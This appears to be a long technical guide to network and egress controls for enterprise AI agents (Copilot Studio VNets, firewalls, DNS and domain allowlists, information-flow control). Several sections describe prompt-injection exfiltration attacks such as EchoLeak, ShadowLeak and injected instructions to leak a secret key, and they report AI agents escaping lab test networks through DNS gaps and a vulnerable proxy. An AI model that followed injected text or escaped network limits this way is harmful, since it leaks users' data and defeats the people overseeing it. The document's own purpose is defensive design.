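People who work from home are the main difficulty for a company like Alder. It can send all their traffic through the office VPN, but then a VPN failure also locks them out of Dataverse. Or it can list their home IP addresses, which internet providers may change without notice and may assign to several households at once. With 300 home workers, the second option won't work if each needs a separate entry, because the Power Platform firewall accepts at most 200 ranges.

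IPv6, the newer system with far more addresses, causes a more confusing failure. A laptop that can use both IPv4 and IPv6 usually connects over IPv6, as Hsu and colleagues mention in passing. If Alder lists only the IPv4 range 203.0.113.0/24 and its office also has IPv6, the firewall may block an employee at her own desk. For a related Power Platform setting, Microsoft tells administrators to enter both the IPv4 and IPv6 ranges of their networks.

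IPv6 makes address rules more precise in most places, because providers typically give each site its own block, a /64 or larger. Hsu and colleagues found that only 5.6% of IPv6 requests came from massively shared blocks. However, one large American broadband and mobile provider sent 47% of its IPv6 traffic from such blocks.

The setting with the advice about both ranges restricts shared access signatures, which are signed tokens that let the holder read or write stored files. Administrators can limit these tokens to a list of ranges, as with the firewall, or use IP binding, which ties each token to the address that requested it. Binding avoids the need to maintain a list, but Microsoft warns that it doesn't work correctly on networks that use address pools, reverse proxies or address translation. Suppose the employee's request for a token leaves Alder's office through 203.0.113.20 and her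 next request, to save a file, leaves through 203.0.113.21. The save fails because the token is valid only for the first address. A list containing the whole range would accept both addresses.

Administrators can also combine the two methods. If they require both, the pool problem remains. If they require either one, the token works anywhere in the listed ranges, and elsewhere the binding check applies. Microsoft says this behavior is intended. It would suit Alder, whose office has a known range and whose engineers travel. A change to the setting may not take effect for 30 minutes or more.

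Alder has to keep track of Microsoft's addresses as well as its own. Microsoft does not give an environment a fixed public address, and customers have found that their firewall rules stopped matching after they copied an environment or restored one from a backup. Microsoft recommends service tags or Azure's networking products to anyone who relies on addresses.

Microsoft keeps the tags up to date, but only products that understand tags pick up the changes automatically. A firewall in Alder's office may need a script that fetches the current ranges from Microsoft's Service Tag Discovery API. Snowflake needs similar upkeep because its inbound rules don't accept domain names. *Unlocking Secure Agentic Access*, a blog guide to connecting a Copilot Studio agent to Snowflake, explains how to look up the environment's region, extract the matching connector ranges from a file that Microsoft updates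 weekly and copy them into a Snowflake network policy. It recommends automating this and testing the agent after each change. If the company misses a new address, the agent may suddenly be unable to read its data, even though the company has changed nothing. For tighter security, the guide suggests a private connection to Snowflake.

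## Sending an agent's traffic through a private network

Alder's database has to accept Microsoft's shared connector addresses because the agent's queries have no address of their own. Power Platform's Virtual Network support gives them one. A virtual network is a private network that a customer controls inside a provider's cloud, in this case Microsoft's Azure. Once Alder links its virtual network to the agent's environment, the database connector makes its calls from a private address in that network. Alder can then block the shared addresses, which other customers' connectors also use.

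The feature covers outbound traffic only, so it doesn't change who can reach the agent. *Architecture of Azure VNet support for Power Platform* (Hiyama, 2024) dates the feature's release to 2024. At its Build conference the next year, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview that extended the feature to Copilot Studio's own web requests and telemetry.

### How the platform joins Alder's network

The work starts in Azure, where Alder needs a subscription. A network administrator creates a virtual network with private addresses, say 10.100.0.0/16, and sets aside a block of them, the subnet 10.100.1.0/24, for Power Platform. She then delegates the subnet, which allows Power Platform to place its own software there. The subnet must be empty, and Alder can't use it for anything else afterwards.

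Next, the network administrator creates an enterprise policy, an Azure record that identifies the delegated subnet. The policy takes effect only after a Power Platform administrator links it to the agent's environment, which must be a Managed Environment. Creating the network and linking the policy require different permissions, and in larger companies different people often do them. In that case, the network administrator also has to give the Power Platform administrator read access to the policy. Several environments can share one policy, but each policy needs its own subnet.

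Power Platform uses the subnet when the agent calls a tool. When an employee asks about customer 4471 and the agent runs its database tool, Power Platform runs the connector in a container, an isolated package of software with its own network connection. The container runs on Microsoft's infrastructure but takes an address from Alder's subnet, such as 10.100.1.7, and its calls to other systems leave from that address. According to Microsoft's *Virtual Network support white paper*, the platform sends the container its instructions over a separate local channel that allows only certain types of messages.

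Those calls then follow Alder's own rules. A route table determines where the traffic goes next, and a network security group, a list of rules about addresses and ports, determines whether it may go there. Alder also controls name lookups and any route to the internet, while Microsoft controls the containers. Another customer's agent can't use the subnet, because Microsoft accepts calls into it only from the linked environments.

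*Portal Walkthrough*, a guide for administrators at American financial firms, allows four to eight hours for the whole job, not counting the wait for approvals. It allows 30 to 45 minutes for the IP firewall and a related cookie setting.

### Following the query

Suppose Alder has moved its customer database to Azure SQL, Microsoft's hosted database service. Alder gives the database a private endpoint, a private address inside the virtual network for reaching a cloud service. The endpoint's address is 10.100.2.5. It is in a second subnet because the delegated subnet can't hold it.

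The connector's settings identify the database by name, alder-crm.database.windows.net, so the container has to look up its address in DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. On the public internet, this lookup returns a public Microsoft address. To make it return the private address, Alder sets up a private DNS zone, a set of name records that apply only in the networks Alder links to it. For Azure SQL, the zone is named privatelink.database.windows.net, and it contains a record that pairs Alder's database with 10.100.2.5.

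With the zone in place, the lookup returns 10.100.2.5. The container opens a connection to that address, Alder's security rules allow it, and the endpoint passes it to the database without using the public internet. The database then checks the login, as it did before. The customer's record returns to the connector by the same route.

A mistake in the name lookup can go unnoticed. If Alder forgets to link the zone to the virtual network, the connector gets the public address. If the subnet has no route to the internet, the query then fails and exposes the mistake. But if the subnet has such a route and the database still accepts public connections from it, the query succeeds over the public address. *Portal Walkthrough* asks administrators to look up the name from a machine inside the network and keep a screenshot showing that the returned address begins with 10.

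### If the public address stays open

Adding a private endpoint leaves the database's public address open. *Portal Walkthrough* lists disabling public access as a separate step after creating the endpoint. If Alder skips that step, a thief with the builder's database password could still log in from any address that the database's existing firewall rules allow. If those rules still allow the connectors' shared addresses, the thief could even connect through their own Power Platform environment.

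Testing the agent wouldn't reveal this, because the agent's queries take the private route and work normally. Alder has to try the public address from outside. Once it has disabled public access, the stolen password works only for someone who can get into Alder's network. An administrator who disables public access before the endpoint and the name lookup work will cut off the agent.

If Alder keeps the database on its own server, it needs a link between the office and the virtual network instead of a private endpoint. Azure offers a private line (ExpressRoute) and an encrypted tunnel over the internet (VPN Gateway). Once the link is in place, Alder can delete the firewall rule for the AzureConnectors tag. The server's certificate has to come from a well-known certificate authority, because Microsoft doesn't let customers add their own authorities to the list that Power Platform trusts. Many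 companies issue their own certificates for internal servers and may have to replace some of them.

The few connectors that depend on Windows authentication or third-party drivers can't use the virtual network. They need an on-premises data gateway, a program that Alder would run on its own servers to relay requests. Before 2024 this gateway was the usual way to reach a private database. Hiyama gives reasons to avoid it, including that it limits the size of requests, doesn't support Entra ID authentication and leaves the customer with a cluster of servers to maintain.

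### How large a subnet

Each container takes one address and can handle several requests at once. An environment in use has at least four containers and typically 10 to 30, depending on traffic. Based on a year of its own usage data, Microsoft recommends 25 to 30 addresses for each production environment and 6 to 10 for each development or test environment. Azure also reserves five addresses in every subnet.

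If Alder has two production environments, it needs 2 × 30 + 5 = 65 addresses. A /26 subnet has only 64, so Alder needs a /25, which has 128. At the lower recommendation of 25 addresses per environment, Alder would need 55 and a /26 would be enough. In Microsoft's examples, a company with four production environments needs 4 × 30 + 5 = 125 addresses and gets a /25, and a company with twenty test environments needs 20 × 10 + 5 = 205 and gets a /24.

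The first of those companies has three spare addresses, too few for a fifth production environment. The range is hard to change later, and if an administrator changes it while the subnet is in use, the environment stops working. Microsoft's overview tells customers to remove the feature from the environment, make the change and turn the feature back on, while Microsoft's *Set up virtual network support for Power Platform* tells them to contact Microsoft Support. If a subnet is too small, the platform may throttle the agent's requests at busy times.

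An older version of the set-up guide specified at least a /24 in every case, and *Portal Walkthrough* still recommends that size for production. That suits a company with private addresses to spare, but companies that have connected many offices and clouds may have none, because connected networks can't use overlapping ranges. Hiyama suggests that these companies put Azure Firewall in front of the subnet to translate its addresses, so that they aren't exposed to the rest of the company's network. Microsoft (2025) planned to start displaying used and available addresses at the end of October 2025 to help customers judge how much room they have left.

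### The second region

Microsoft runs most Power Platform regions from a pair of Azure regions, so that one can take over if the other fails. An environment in Europe uses West Europe and North Europe, so Alder needs a virtual network and a delegated subnet in each. The two subnets need the same number of available addresses, and the enterprise policy lists both networks. The same applies to test environments. A few Power Platform regions, including Sweden and Italy, have only one Azure region and need only one network.

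The second subnet is of little use if the agent can't reach the database from it. Alder could create a private endpoint in each region. This design, one of several that Hiyama lists, keeps working if a region fails. The two endpoints need separate DNS zones, because in a shared zone their records would have the same name. Alternatively, Alder could keep one endpoint and connect the two virtual networks by peering, Azure's direct link between networks. This is simpler, but the agent loses access to the database if the region with the endpoint fails.

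A company can easily overlook a fault in the second region, because everything works until the platform switches to it. *Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry vnet Integration*, a practitioner's notes from December 2025, advises making the two networks match, with identical endpoints and DNS. It also warns that the admin centre sometimes reports success when the set-up has failed, and recommends Microsoft's separate diagnostic tools.

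### Why public services stop working

Suppose Alder writes a custom connector that looks up parcels on a carrier's public website. The connector works until Alder links the environment to the virtual network. It then runs in the delegated subnet, where containers have no internet access by default, so every lookup fails. For this reason, Microsoft tells customers to check their connectors and plug-in code before they turn the feature on.

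To restore access, Alder attaches a NAT gateway to the subnet in each region. Each gateway replaces the containers' private addresses with a fixed public one and sends their requests to the internet. This also lets suppliers that restrict access by address, such as the carrier, allow Alder's own fixed addresses, one for each region, instead of Microsoft's shared set.

But a NAT gateway doesn't filter traffic by destination, so Alder has also reopened a path from its containers to the rest of the internet. Azure Firewall can restrict that path. If a service Alder depends on runs in Azure, Alder could also move it into the virtual network or give it a private endpoint.

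### What uses the private network

Linking the environment moves only some of the agent's traffic to the private network. The table combines Microsoft's lists with the practitioner's notes from December 2025.

| Part of the agent | Route |
|---|---|
| Connectors for SQL Server, Azure SQL Data Warehouse, Blob Storage, File Storage, Queues and Key Vault | Private |
| Custom connectors and "HTTP with Microsoft Entra ID (preauthorized)" | Private |
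| Dataverse plug-ins, which are pieces of custom code | Private, except for the "Azure-aware" type |
| HTTP Request steps in a Copilot Studio conversation | Private |
| Telemetry sent to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service | Private |
| Azure AI Search as a knowledge source | Private, according to the notes |
| Azure AI Search as a tool, if it is behind a private endpoint | Didn't work, according to the notes |
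| A Foundry agent added to a Copilot Studio agent, if it is behind a private endpoint | Didn't work, according to the notes |
| Bot Framework skills, an older kind of add-on | Public, from Microsoft's listed addresses |
| Channels, model calls and the email connector | Not on Microsoft's lists |

The last row matters most for Alder. Microsoft lists three uses of the virtual network in Copilot Studio: HTTP requests, telemetry and supported connectors. The employee's question still arrives through Teams, and the agent still sends the customer's record to a language model outside Alder's network. The email connector presumably still uses Microsoft's shared addresses. Microsoft could be clearer about this. A reader who commented on Hiyama's article was unsure whether the change would break all of an environment's calls to public services or only those from supported connectors.

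The list is organized by connector, so support for one part of a service doesn't extend to the others. LeRoy (2026), in *Azure Table Storage with Power Platform VNet Integration*, couldn't reach Azure's table storage from such an environment, although the storage service's blobs, files and queues all have supported connectors. An AI-generated reply on Microsoft's forum suggested putting a small web service in the virtual network and calling it through a custom connector, an approach consistent with Microsoft's documentation. The reply also listed Snowflake and Databricks as supported connectors, but the white paper includes neither, so a company that relies on either should test it first.

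### Foundry, AgentCore and Google's Agent Runtime

Copilot Studio runs the agent on Microsoft's infrastructure and routes only some of its calls through the customer's network. Platforms for developers who build their own agents divide the work between the provider and the customer's network differently.

Microsoft Foundry Agent Service supports two kinds of agent. A hosted agent is a program that the customer writes and packages, and it runs in a small virtual machine attached to a subnet the customer has delegated. A prompt agent consists of instructions and settings and runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* explains that both kinds make their tool calls through a data proxy, a relay that serves one project and takes its addresses from the customer's subnet. A hosted agent's other traffic goes out directly from its own address, so a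 firewall rule that covers only that address would miss the agent's tool calls.

All prompt agents in a project share the proxy, so a firewall can't distinguish between them by address. Microsoft recommends a /24 subnet for Foundry agents because a /27 supports only about 17 simultaneous sessions with hosted agents, and updates temporarily need extra addresses while old and new versions run side by side.

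Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* states that Code Interpreter, the tool that lets an agent write and run code, can't fetch files from the customer's storage when the agent uses private networking. Developers can work around this in code but not in the web portal. For hosted agents, the registry that stores the agent's program has to keep its public address, so only its login protects it. The customer must also choose private networking for hosted agents when creating the Foundry account and can't add it later. Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access* adds that agents must use an Entra identity to reach a private Azure AI Search service, since access keys don't work there. Because there is no key to copy, this restriction probably helps security.

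Customers who don't want to run their own network can choose one that Microsoft manages. It limits agents to approved Azure resources and avoids overlapping addresses.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime runs the agent in an environment Amazon manages and gives it network interfaces in the customer's virtual network, which Amazon and Google call a VPC. In an example from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the customer puts the agent's interfaces in one security group and a database in another. One rule lets the first group open connections to the second on the database's port, and a matching rule lets the second accept them. The rules refer to groups rather than addresses, so they don't need updating when an address changes. Agents with the same subnets and security groups share interfaces, so an agent that handles sensitive data should have its own security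 group.

AgentCore's documentation is also the most explicit about model calls. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* explains that calls to Amazon Bedrock, the company's model service, leave through the customer's network interfaces. In a network with no internet access, the customer must create a private endpoint for every Amazon service the agent uses. The basic set covers the agent's program files, storage and logs, so an agent that uses a Bedrock model needs another endpoint for Bedrock. Unlike Foundry, AgentCore can fetch the agent's program over a private route.

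Code Interpreter and the browser tool each have their own network setting, which a developer must configure separately from the agent's. Sending the agent's traffic through a private network also doesn't close its public endpoint. According to AWS's guide, callers can still reach the endpoint from the internet until the customer adds a policy that admits only certain networks or addresses.

AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to outside tools, gained a private route to tool servers in April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway and Identity support VPC egress* (2026). Like Power Platform, it has difficulty with internally issued certificates, so AWS suggests placing a load balancer with a public certificate in front of the server.

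Google's Agent Runtime runs the agent in a network that Google manages. Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime* describes an interface that connects this network to the customer's and a DNS setting that lets the agent find private services by name. The subnet can be as small as a /28 (16 addresses). Once the customer adds the interface, the agent has no route to the internet unless the customer builds one, for example through a proxy server. To change an existing interface, the customer must recreate the agent's resources.

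| | Foundry Agent Service | Bedrock AgentCore | Google Agent Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the private network | The customer, or Microsoft if the customer prefers | The customer | The customer, with a link to Google's network |
| Where the agent runs | Hosted agents in the customer's subnet, prompt agents on Microsoft's machines | On Amazon's side, with interfaces in the customer's subnets | In Google's network |
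| Model calls | Route not specified | Through the customer's network, for Bedrock models | Route not specified |
| Code execution | Works, but can't fetch files from private storage | Private if the customer sets it separately | Route not specified |
| Notable exception | Registry for hosted agents stays public | Agent's own endpoint stays public by default | Interface can't be changed in place |

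The model call is the largest gap in this comparison for a company that wants to keep customers' records off public routes. The agent sends the record to the model along with the question, and a private route to the database doesn't determine how the record gets from the agent to the model. Customers of Foundry or Google would need to ask the provider how that traffic is routed.

### What the firewall can see

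With a virtual network, Alder can send its connectors' traffic through a firewall and log it, which it could not do while the connectors ran entirely on Microsoft's side. Hiyama points out that neither a NAT gateway nor a private endpoint records traffic, and recommends Azure Firewall to anyone who needs a log.

Each entry would show that 10.100.1.7 connected to the database at 9:20, and perhaps how much data it transferred. It wouldn't show which agent or employee was responsible, because one container can serve many requests. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the time with the conversation transcripts. The entry also wouldn't show the query, which is normally encrypted. Some firewalls can decrypt traffic, read it and re-encrypt it with their own certificate. Microsoft tells Foundry customers to make sure theirs doesn't, because the substituted certificate can make the agent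 fail. Power Platform requires certificates from well-known authorities, so the substitution would probably cause the same problem there.

Microsoft claims that private networking in Copilot Studio "mitigates the risks of data exfiltration" (the unauthorised removal of data), which is true of some attacks. If an attacker gets a custom connector to contact an unfamiliar server, the request fails in a subnet with no route to the internet. But private routing doesn't stop a prompt injection in a customer's complaint from making the agent email other customers' records to a stranger. The agent reads the records through the private endpoint, and every network rule allows this because the agent uses the same connection to answer ordinary questions.

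The email then leaves through a connector that the virtual network doesn't cover. Even if Alder could route that connector through its firewall, the connection would be to the same mail service that the agent uses to send customers their tracking numbers, and the recipient's address would be encrypted.

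## Limiting where an agent can send data

Egress filtering can stop an agent from sending a customer's record to an unfamiliar server. An administrator can base the rules on network addresses, domain names or the agent's connectors. Each kind of rule checks different information about an outbound call, so a call that passes one may fail another.

### One parcel lookup, three checks

An employee asks Alder's agent whether parcel 88120 has left the depot. The agent calls its custom connector for the carrier's website, and the connector has to fetch the page /parcels/88120 from api.carrier.example.

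A connector policy can stop this call before it leaves the platform. Power Platform's data policies can block a whole connector or individual actions within it, so Alder could allow the action that looks up a parcel but block the one that changes its delivery address. Some research systems also check the values the model has filled in, such as an email's recipient.

If the policy allows the action, the connector sends its request from 10.100.1.7 to 192.0.2.40 on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An address rule can check only these details. If several websites share 192.0.2.40, the rule allows all of them. If the carrier moves to a new address, the rule wrongly blocks it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the Kubernetes server platform, calls address rules insufficient for outside services because those services' addresses change,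 and requires rules based on names.

Address rules are better at blocking access to internal systems, because a company knows those systems' addresses. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking an agent's requests to private ranges and cloud metadata addresses unless they are clearly needed. A program can often get its server's credentials from a metadata address. Alder would need an exception for its database.

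A web gateway is a proxy that checks each request's domain name, such as api.carrier.example, before passing it on. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can read the URL path, the contents and the HTTP method, such as GET for requesting data or POST for submitting it. The gateway in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, works this way, applying an ordered list of rules on host, path and method and refusing any request that no rule allows.

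| Check | What it knows about the parcel lookup | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connector policy | The connector and action, and sometimes the parcel number | Where the carrier's server sends the data next |
| Address and port rule | 10.100.1.7 to 192.0.2.40, port 443 | The website's name and the request's contents |
| Domain rule at a gateway | api.carrier.example, plus the page and method if it decrypts | Whose account receives the data on a shared service |

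A gateway can check only the traffic that reaches it, so the test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, combines a proxy with a firewall rule. The proxy permits 205 domains that developers commonly need, and the firewall rule rejects any traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts.

### Global Secure Access for agents

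By default, a Copilot Studio agent sends outbound traffic directly to the internet, where Microsoft says the customer can't see or filter it. Customers can instead route this traffic through Global Secure Access, Entra's cloud-based proxy service. An administrator turns on forwarding in the Power Platform admin centre for one environment or a group of environments. Makers must then edit and save each existing custom connector, or its traffic will still go directly to the internet.

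Forwarding records traffic but doesn't block it. The administrator also has to write policies, which can filter websites by category or address, block known malicious sites, or control file transfers. These policies take effect only after the administrator links them to the service's baseline profile. If Alder writes a policy but forgets to link it, its agent can still reach a forbidden site, and the service will only record the traffic.

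The baseline profile applies to the whole tenant, and agents can't yet use profiles assigned through Conditional Access, so Alder can't give its help-desk agent one list of destinations and its marketing agent another. The baseline also covers other internet traffic that passes through the service, such as staff browsing. Because the baseline has the lowest priority, Alder could probably keep it strict for agents and give staff a less restrictive profile through Conditional Access.

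A newer condition lets a rule apply only to agent traffic. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Web Content Filtering* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, it works only for connections from devices that run the Global Secure Access client. Alder's agent runs on Microsoft's servers, so the condition wouldn't help.

Microsoft's sample policy blocks categories such as illegal software and web repositories. An attacker's newly registered website may not belong to any blocked category, so Alder would be safer with an allowlist. Microsoft says changes to these policies usually take effect in under five minutes.

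When the service blocks a request, the agent receives the error "502 Bad Gateway" or "403 Forbidden", depending on the tool. Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* lists this as a known issue. An employee who sees a 502 would reasonably think the carrier's website is down. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* returns the reason with each refusal, which would save Alder's support staff some time. Global Secure Access records which agent made each request, but under the agent's internal name rather than the one staff know.

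Microsoft (2026) declared these controls generally available on 1 May 2026. In June, Microsoft still labelled them a preview in its Power Platform guide, but no longer in its Entra overview. Customers need Microsoft 365 E5 or a licence for Entra Internet Access.

### Traffic the gateway doesn't filter

Microsoft's documentation divides an agent's traffic as follows.

| Traffic | Filtered? |
|---|---|
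| HTTP request steps and custom connectors | Yes |
| Connectors to tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agent tools | Yes |
| Listed connectors, including Outlook, Teams, Slack, Google Drive, Amazon S3 and Dataverse | Yes |
| Connectors not on the list, including SQL Server | No |
| Dataverse and Azure SQL as knowledge sources | No |
| Bing search, including public websites and Wikipedia as knowledge | No |
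| Prompts, agent flows, Computer Use and child agents | No |
| Calls to language models | No |

The two entries for Dataverse differ because they describe different features. The gateway filters an agent's calls to the Dataverse connector as a tool, but it doesn't filter the agent's searches of Dataverse as a knowledge source while it prepares an answer.

These exclusions come from a May 2026 copy of Microsoft's guide. They probably still apply, because the change log in Daily.Entra.News' *Configure Custom Headers*, which runs to early November, lists a spelling correction to what appears to be the same guide but no change to the exclusions. The log only summarizes changes, so it could have missed an edit.

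The exclusion of agent flows and Computer Use matters most for data theft. An agent flow is a fixed series of automated steps that an agent can start, and Computer Use lets an agent operate a browser or desktop program. If a maker moved the parcel lookup from the custom connector into an agent flow, the lookup would probably no longer pass through the gateway, even though nobody had changed a security setting. Alder should decide separately whether its makers may use these tools.

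The same change log lists a new firewall for MCP traffic, which can allow or block particular servers and methods. This gives the gateway some of the precision of a connector policy. Alder would need to check that the firewall works for Copilot Studio agents before relying on it.

### When the permitted destination leaks

An allowlist protects data only if the permitted destinations keep it safe. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a vulnerability of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). An email from outside a company could cause Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking anything. The app that displayed Copilot's answers had an allowlist of domains from which it could load content. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so data could pass through a permitted domain to one that wasn't on the list.

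The security company Aim Labs reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5.

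Global Secure Access for agents wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the request came from the user's app and not from an agent's connector. A domain rule that covered the app's requests would also have failed if it allowed Microsoft's Teams domains, as most Microsoft customers would want. A rule that allowed only the Teams pages the app needed would have been more likely to work.

Vendors can also remove the route through which data leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how Amazon dealt with a leak in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying links. This is a crude solution, since people often want the links, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a perfect list of safe domains.

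OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. Through a flaw known as ShadowLeak, text in an email could cause the agent to send inbox data to an outside web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

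If an agent runs entirely on the provider's side, a company must either use whatever destination controls the provider offers or limit what the agent can read.

### Filtering name lookups

A company can block every connection to an outside server and still let data out through DNS lookups. If the company's resolver, the server that answers these lookups, doesn't know a site's address, it sends the site's name to a server run on behalf of the domain's owner. A program could therefore put data in the name, and the domain's owner would receive it even if the firewall blocked the connection that normally follows the lookup.

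A rule on the agent's own connections doesn't stop data from leaving in DNS lookups, because the agent contacts only the company's resolver, which it needs for ordinary work. The resolver has to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist. It should also limit the types of DNS record it returns, since some types hold free text instead of addresses.

Network limits of this kind failed at at least two AI laboratories in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had reached outside organisations' systems through misconfigured test networks. In September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in name-lookup filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. These incidents involved test and training systems, not platforms where customers run their agents.

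OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI also restricted DNS lookups to a short list of domains and record types, and that its investigation found other cases of agents using DNS to reach outside services. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

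The proxy can also be the weak point. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes another case from that year, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment through a vulnerable software-package proxy. Companies that run their own gateway need to patch it like any other server that untrusted programs can reach.

### How well allowlists work in tests

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared network rules with warnings to the model. They gave an agent a secret key and asked it to summarise web pages that contained instructions to send the key to an outside server. Without any defence, the key or part of it reached that server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of these runs, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the reply would have missed the leak.

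They then tested defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |

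The allowlist blocked every attempt even though the agent followed the injected instruction every time. This is the main advantage of a check outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the same argument for its own defence, which checks destinations with ordinary code so that whether the check applies doesn't depend on the model.

But the 0% for the allowlist mainly confirms that the list worked as written, because Lan and colleagues put the attacker's server on a domain that was clearly outside it. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a compromised legitimate site or a permitted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. The experiment also used one small model, placed the secret directly in the model's input and didn't test leaks through DNS. The difference between warnings and network rules is convincing, but the exact rates probably won't apply to Alder's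 agent.

Content filters can also miss a secret that is sent in pieces. When the injected text told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately, each request looked more innocent. The attack also failed more often because the small model struggled with the longer instructions, but a stronger model might be able to follow them.

Rules on an agent's actions can stop some leaks that domain rules allow. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to text injected to misdirect them. When the attacker controlled the underlying model, data theft by email succeeded in 90% of attempts without the rules and in none with them. Theft by posting to a web page fell from 100% to zero. Eighteen other attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy did not forbid a dangerous combination of actions. Whoever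 writes the policy has to identify each such combination in advance.

### Following the data

Alder's email connector must be able to write to any customer, so whether an email is safe depends on what it contains. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them when the agent tries to send something. One label records who may read the data, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest label of each kind.

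Suppose the permitted readers of customer 4471's record are Alder staff and customer 4471, and the agent has read both the record and an untrusted complaint from outside. If the employee asks the agent to email the tracking number to customer 4471, the system allows it because the customer is a permitted reader. If text in the complaint makes the agent try to email a stranger, the system blocks the email because the stranger isn't a permitted reader and the agent has read untrusted text.

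*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes FIDES, a system with a permissive and a restrictive policy for such cases. The permissive policy, which gives the results above, allows a message if the recipient may read the data or if everything the agent has read is trusted. The restrictive policy requires both conditions, so it would also block the legitimate email to customer 4471 because the agent had read the complaint. Both policies treat a recipient as unauthorised if the message contains an untrusted link, since a link can also carry data.

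Labels tend to spread. If the agent reads customer 4471's record and then customer 5120's, only Alder's staff are permitted to read both. A strict system would then stop the agent from emailing either customer, even about that customer's own parcel, until it started over.

In some tests, this greatly reduces how many tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES policy. They completed 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which tracks where data came from, and 83.7% with a simpler defence that limits the agent to tools chosen from the user's request. The FIDES figure comes from the paper's own implementation of that policy, so the developers of FIDES might get a better result, but the gap of about 50 percentage points between FIDES and the simpler defence is large.

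*APPA* (2026) has more encouraging results for a system designed to let an agent recover after the controls restrict it. No attack succeeded in its protected runs. Across 80 data-theft scenarios per model, agents failed to complete the legitimate task 30 times with one model, 16 with another and 10 with a third. Some of these failures came from a flaw in the benchmark, which asked agents to look up a customer but gave them credit only if they also resolved the customer's support ticket.

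In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated whether dividing work among several agents keeps sensitivity labels from spreading. Each of their 1,000 random tasks had 20 tool calls. When four of those calls involved sensitive data and five agents shared the work, sending everything through a central coordinator increased the share of calls marked sensitive by about five percentage points compared with direct links between agents, because the coordinator picked up the label from sensitive data and spread it to later work.

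In a simulation by Gregory and colleagues, labels spread less when agents were linked directly, when there were more agents, and when particular agents held the sensitive tools. But if every agent can contact every other, going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, so they argue that these systems need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation counted marked calls and used no language model, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail.

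### Narrowing what the agent can send

Alder can get much of the benefit without labelling all its data, starting by making its allowlist entries as narrow as possible. If a supplier keeps delivery files in Azure storage at supplier.blob.core.windows.net, Alder should permit that exact name. The entry *.blob.core.windows.net would also admit storage that an attacker could rent in a few minutes. Allowing any domain where strangers can publish pages or create accounts carries the same risk.

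Even a rule that allows one exact name can be too broad. *Avalon-M1* describes agents that were supposed to repair code and could download packages from a public site. The site also supplied later versions of that code, with the repairs included. The developers had to place a rule blocking each of those packages ahead of the rule that allowed the rest of the site. An audit mode, like the one in Power Platform's IP firewall, helps find such problems before enforcement.

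Services such as Slack and Dropbox use the same domains for all their customers. For these, Global Secure Access can add a header to each request. Some services use this header to restrict access to accounts from approved organisations. Alder would have to test whether this works for its agent's traffic.

For email, the safest change is to stop the model from choosing the recipient. Alder could replace the general email action with one that accepts only an order number, and have ordinary code look up the customer's address. The agent could then no longer email strangers. But the customer who wrote the malicious complaint also has an address on file, and the agent could still send him other people's records, so Alder would also have the code write the message from a template with space only for the tracking number.

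Alder can require an employee's approval for messages that need free text. Requiring approval for every network request wouldn't work, because people would lose most of the agent's benefit and, as Lan and colleagues point out, usually can't judge whether a technical-looking request is legitimate. An employee can judge an email more easily if the screen shows the recipient and the full text, including any links.

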